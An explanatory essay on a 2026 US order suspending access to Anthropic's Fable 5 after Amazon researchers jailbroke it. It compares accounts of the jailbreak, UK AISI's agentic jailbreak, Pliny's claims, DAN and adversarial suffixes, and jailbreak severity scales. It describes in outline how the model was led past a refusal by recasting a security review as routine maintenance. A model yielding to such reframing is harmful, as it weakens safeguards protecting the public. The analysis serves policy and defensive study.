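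The order was poorly matched to the danger. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while locking out researchers from allied countries. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), called it "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing their research. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to trusted partners. A way around Fable 5's safeguards was not an obvious reason to end those partners' access to Mythos 5.

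### What did Amazon's researchers find?

Amazon has not published the report. The public knows its contents mainly through Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a post in which Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

By her account, the researchers gave several models software with flaws, some already listed in public catalogues and others that the researchers had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but did much the same work when they presented the task as routine maintenance. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. The finding was relevant to attackers because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

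In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the evening of the order, Anthropic described the flaws as minor and said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. On 30 June, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

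If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no advantage on the tasks in Amazon's report. Unlike GAO's study, Anthropic's tests included a comparison with other tools, though the company was testing a claim against its own product. Better testing of the same flaws could not show whether the same approach would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model could, because the researchers already knew about the flaws they chose, and weaker models could find them too.

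The exploit code is the most awkward part for Anthropic. Anthropic did not mention any in its statement of 12 June, and Moussouris said the researchers had assembled the scripts by hand. Anthropic later classed the whole finding as a breach of Fable 5's safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless. That fits the search for flaws, but Anthropic's list of uses, published in July, classes exploit development as a "high-risk" activity that Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. By Anthropic's own categories, one output seems to have gone beyond the margin, even if an attacker could have got the same code from Haiku 4.5.

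### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He said that a highly credible partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls (Fortune, 2026). He hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable 5 could return as soon as possible.

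An Anthropic source told Axios that the company's officials had told the administration that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same things and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. This account and the account of a refusal to fix a danger could describe the same conversation, since a worried official could take Anthropic's view that there was nothing dangerous to fix as a refusal.

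The two sides' accounts of the warning are harder to reconcile. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no sign before the demand that it considered Fable 5 a threat, whereas the official quoted by Axios described hours of talks beforehand. Either way, 90 minutes was too short to train and test the new classifier that a repair required, so Anthropic's practical choice that Friday was whether to withdraw the model voluntarily. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

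The comparison with weaker models did not persuade officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the flaws in Amazon's report mattered less than the abilities that the safeguards restricted. If one company's researchers could partly bypass the safeguards within days of the release, other people might get further.

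That is a good reason to investigate quickly. It justifies withdrawing the model only if a small gap makes a large one likely, which Anthropic disputes because of Fable 5's wide safety margin. Nothing in the published accounts of Amazon's tests suggests that the researchers reached Mythos's most dangerous abilities.

Officials may also have had other reasons. Nolan describes months of hostility between the administration and Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, though The Straits Times noted that the dispute had been easing in parts of the government. An unnamed source complained that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", and according to Kahn, Axios suggested that this might have contributed to the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions a report that a Chinese group had accessed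 the model, which would have been a concern even without a jailbreak. The jailbreak clearly prompted the decision, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have been enough by itself.

### The security experts' objections

Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. The researchers had asked the questions people defending a system would ask, and she thought every AI model should be able to answer them. In the 1990s, opponents of US export controls on encryption had printed computer code on T-shirts and labelled them munitions. She proposed doing the same with the request Amazon's researchers had used.

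Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it, including employees of Nvidia, Google and Adobe. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were very good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but denied that they were "uniquely good" at it. They also warned that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly.

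If Moussouris was the only outsider who had read Amazon's report, the other signatories were relying on secondhand accounts of it. Their main argument did not depend on the report, because many security professionals already used other models to look for flaws and knew what those models could do. Both Moussouris and the other signatories had also just lost a tool they wanted, and Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as its reviewer.

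Some outside criticism supports the officials instead. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and never guarantee that they will act. A researcher with that experience might well appeal to the government, though few researchers can reach the Treasury Secretary.

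CNAS criticised the lack of any procedure and proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try the same attacks on other companies' models. The agencies could then match their response to the risk, from fixing the single gap to requiring identity checks or ending public access. If officials had run such tests on other companies' models before the order, the results would have addressed Anthropic's main factual claim.

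A later comparison suggests that Fable 5 was better protected than some models that the government took no action against. FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI published this in late July, after Anthropic had added a classifier, so it is only indirect evidence about the safeguards in place on 9 June. An official could also still object that a leak from a more capable model is worse.

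### "No universal jailbreak"

Anthropic's strongest defence of its safeguards was that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. Its statement of 12 June listed UK AISI among the testers. But UK AISI had jailbroken Fable 5. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported this in the model card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. The institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps.

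Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", while CNAS describes the institute's finding in terms of the length of the tasks, not their variety. CNAS also calls the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 "universal" but does not use the word for the one against Fable 5. Fixing the jailbreak before launch would not be enough to reconcile the statements, because Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, not merely that none still worked.

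Anthropic also wrote in its statement that it had not received even a narrow jailbreak of concern that "led to a harmful result", which is harder to reconcile with the model card. The claim could be true if the British jailbreak had produced nothing harmful, or if Anthropic meant only reports that arrived after the launch. The statement gave no indication that government testers had jailbroken the model within hours.

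Calling some jailbreaks "universal" can also make narrower ones sound safer than they are. A jailbreak that works for only one kind of attack, but keeps working while the model breaks into a network by itself, could do more damage than one that unlocks single answers on many subjects.

### Pliny's posts and Amazon's report

Pliny the Liberator, who withheld a jailbreak method in July for fear of bans, had publicly claimed in June to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the claim and found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. VPN Central points out that talking a model out of a refusal is different from defeating a separate classifier. Pliny's outputs could therefore have been real without showing that the most important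 protection had failed.

Other people could examine Pliny's posts but not Amazon's report. Sacks still cited a trusted partner's finding as the reason for the order, and Anthropic identified Amazon's report as its source. Officials evidently gave great weight to who was making the claim. Amazon's warning was more believable because the company had technical staff, direct access to the administration and an investment that would suffer if Anthropic did. But Amazon also sells its own Nova models, so its interests were mixed.

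DAN became influential because thousands of people could copy it, but the jailbreak with the largest effect on policy so far only had to be convincing to a few officials. The people who lost access to Fable 5 could not check the evidence. Even Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it had to infer which report had prompted the order.

### What changed before 1 July

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier to detect the behaviour described in it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead.

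Opus 4.8 was among the models that had matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, including the exploit demonstration. The block can stop someone from using Fable 5's additional abilities, but it does little to stop them from getting the results Amazon obtained, because Opus 4.8 could produce those too.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the jailbreak and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that the technique couldn't be blocked but right about the side effects, since Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

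The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Government researchers at CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", although the order had treated the earlier one as inadequate.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It said it would set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research. These promises are voluntary, but the day after the order, a person quoted by Axios called the new situation "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now want to cross the White House. An official said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the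 administration.

### Two scales for severity

Anthropic and the government had argued about whether a jailbreak was serious without an agreed way to measure it. CNAS proposed a measure of seriousness on 26 June. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of another, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each measure has four axes, and the two sets of axes overlap only partly.

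| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain: how far the output goes beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the output is, and whether people could get it elsewhere |
| On how many tasks does it work? | Breadth: the number of different hacking tasks | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields |
| How much work is left for the attacker? | Ease of weaponization: the effort and skill needed to turn the method into an attack | No separate axis |
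| How easily can others get the method? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work on longer tasks? | No separate axis | Depth: a single answer, a conversation, or a long autonomous task |

UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 would rank at the top of CNAS's depth axis, because it worked in agentic tasks. Anthropic's scale has no direct place for that fact. CNAS leaves the weighing of its axes to officials, while Anthropic adds its scores together:

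total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

The total gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it.

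Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools that exist at the time of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have helped an attacker a great deal, but one that finds it today gives no advantage because every scanner already detects it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks at CJS-4, the top of the scale, and a simple database attack of the kind found in tutorials at CJS-0, the bottom.

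### DAN, the suffixes and Amazon's finding on Anthropic's scale

The scores in this table are the author's own, not Anthropic's. Most are in words because the evidence does not support anything finer.

| Author's own scores | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, early 2023 | 0 | High | Medium | Full | CJS-0 |
| Suffixes, July 2023 | 0 | High | High on GPT-3.5, low on Claude 2 | Full for the published strings | CJS-0 |
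| Amazon's finding, June 2026 | 0 | Low to medium | Medium | 0 or full | CJS-0 |

DAN scores high for breadth because users applied the same text to many subjects, and it gets the full score for discoverability because anyone could find it on Reddit. Its ease of weaponization is medium because it was easy to paste but failed for many people. It scores zero for capability gain because the ChatGPT of early 2023 could give little help with hacking beyond what a search engine and published code provided.

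The suffixes get a similar result. One suffix worked on nearly all the test requests with Vicuna, and copying it took no skill. The suffixes hardly ever worked on Claude 2, so an attacker would have needed many retries. The capability gain is zero because Zou and colleagues did not show that the answers would improve on what a hacker already had.

Amazon's finding scores zero for capability gain only if Anthropic's tests of other models are right and the technique would not have worked on harder flaws. It scores above zero for breadth because the technique worked on several flaws, but Amazon apparently showed it on one general kind of task. The request was simple, though the researchers still had to build the scripts by hand.

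Anthropic's draft gives the full discoverability score to a method so easy to find that it "might as well be public", and zero to a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's technique fit both rules until descriptions of it appeared in the days after the order. The draft does not settle which rule takes precedence.

All three demonstrations rate at the bottom of the scale, but DAN's rating is very sensitive to the assessor's judgment. In form, DAN closely matches Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak, a public prompt that works across many tasks. If an assessor decided that ChatGPT gave hackers even slight help, the capability gain would rise from zero to a low score, and DAN's high scores on the other axes would then count. The same kind of prompt on a model as capable as Mythos could be critical. Because the scale rates a jailbreak and a model together, a report that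 a jailbreak works is not enough to place it on the scale.

The zero-gain rule also builds Anthropic's argument of 12 June into the scoring, because it automatically rates a jailbreak as informational if weaker models can match its results. This is a sensible way to measure immediate harm, but it gives no weight to the officials' worry that a harmless result could be an early sign of a weakness in the safeguards around a dangerous model. An assessor could use the power to raise a level, and Anthropic lists the lack of any quick fix as one possible reason to do so. Moussouris defended Anthropic by claiming that Amazon's technique was unfixable, but her claim would then count in favour of a higher rating.

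In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. The system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It resembles CVSS, the standard scale for rating flaws in ordinary software. Assessors will still have to agree on the capability gain, the score Anthropic and the administration would have disputed in June.
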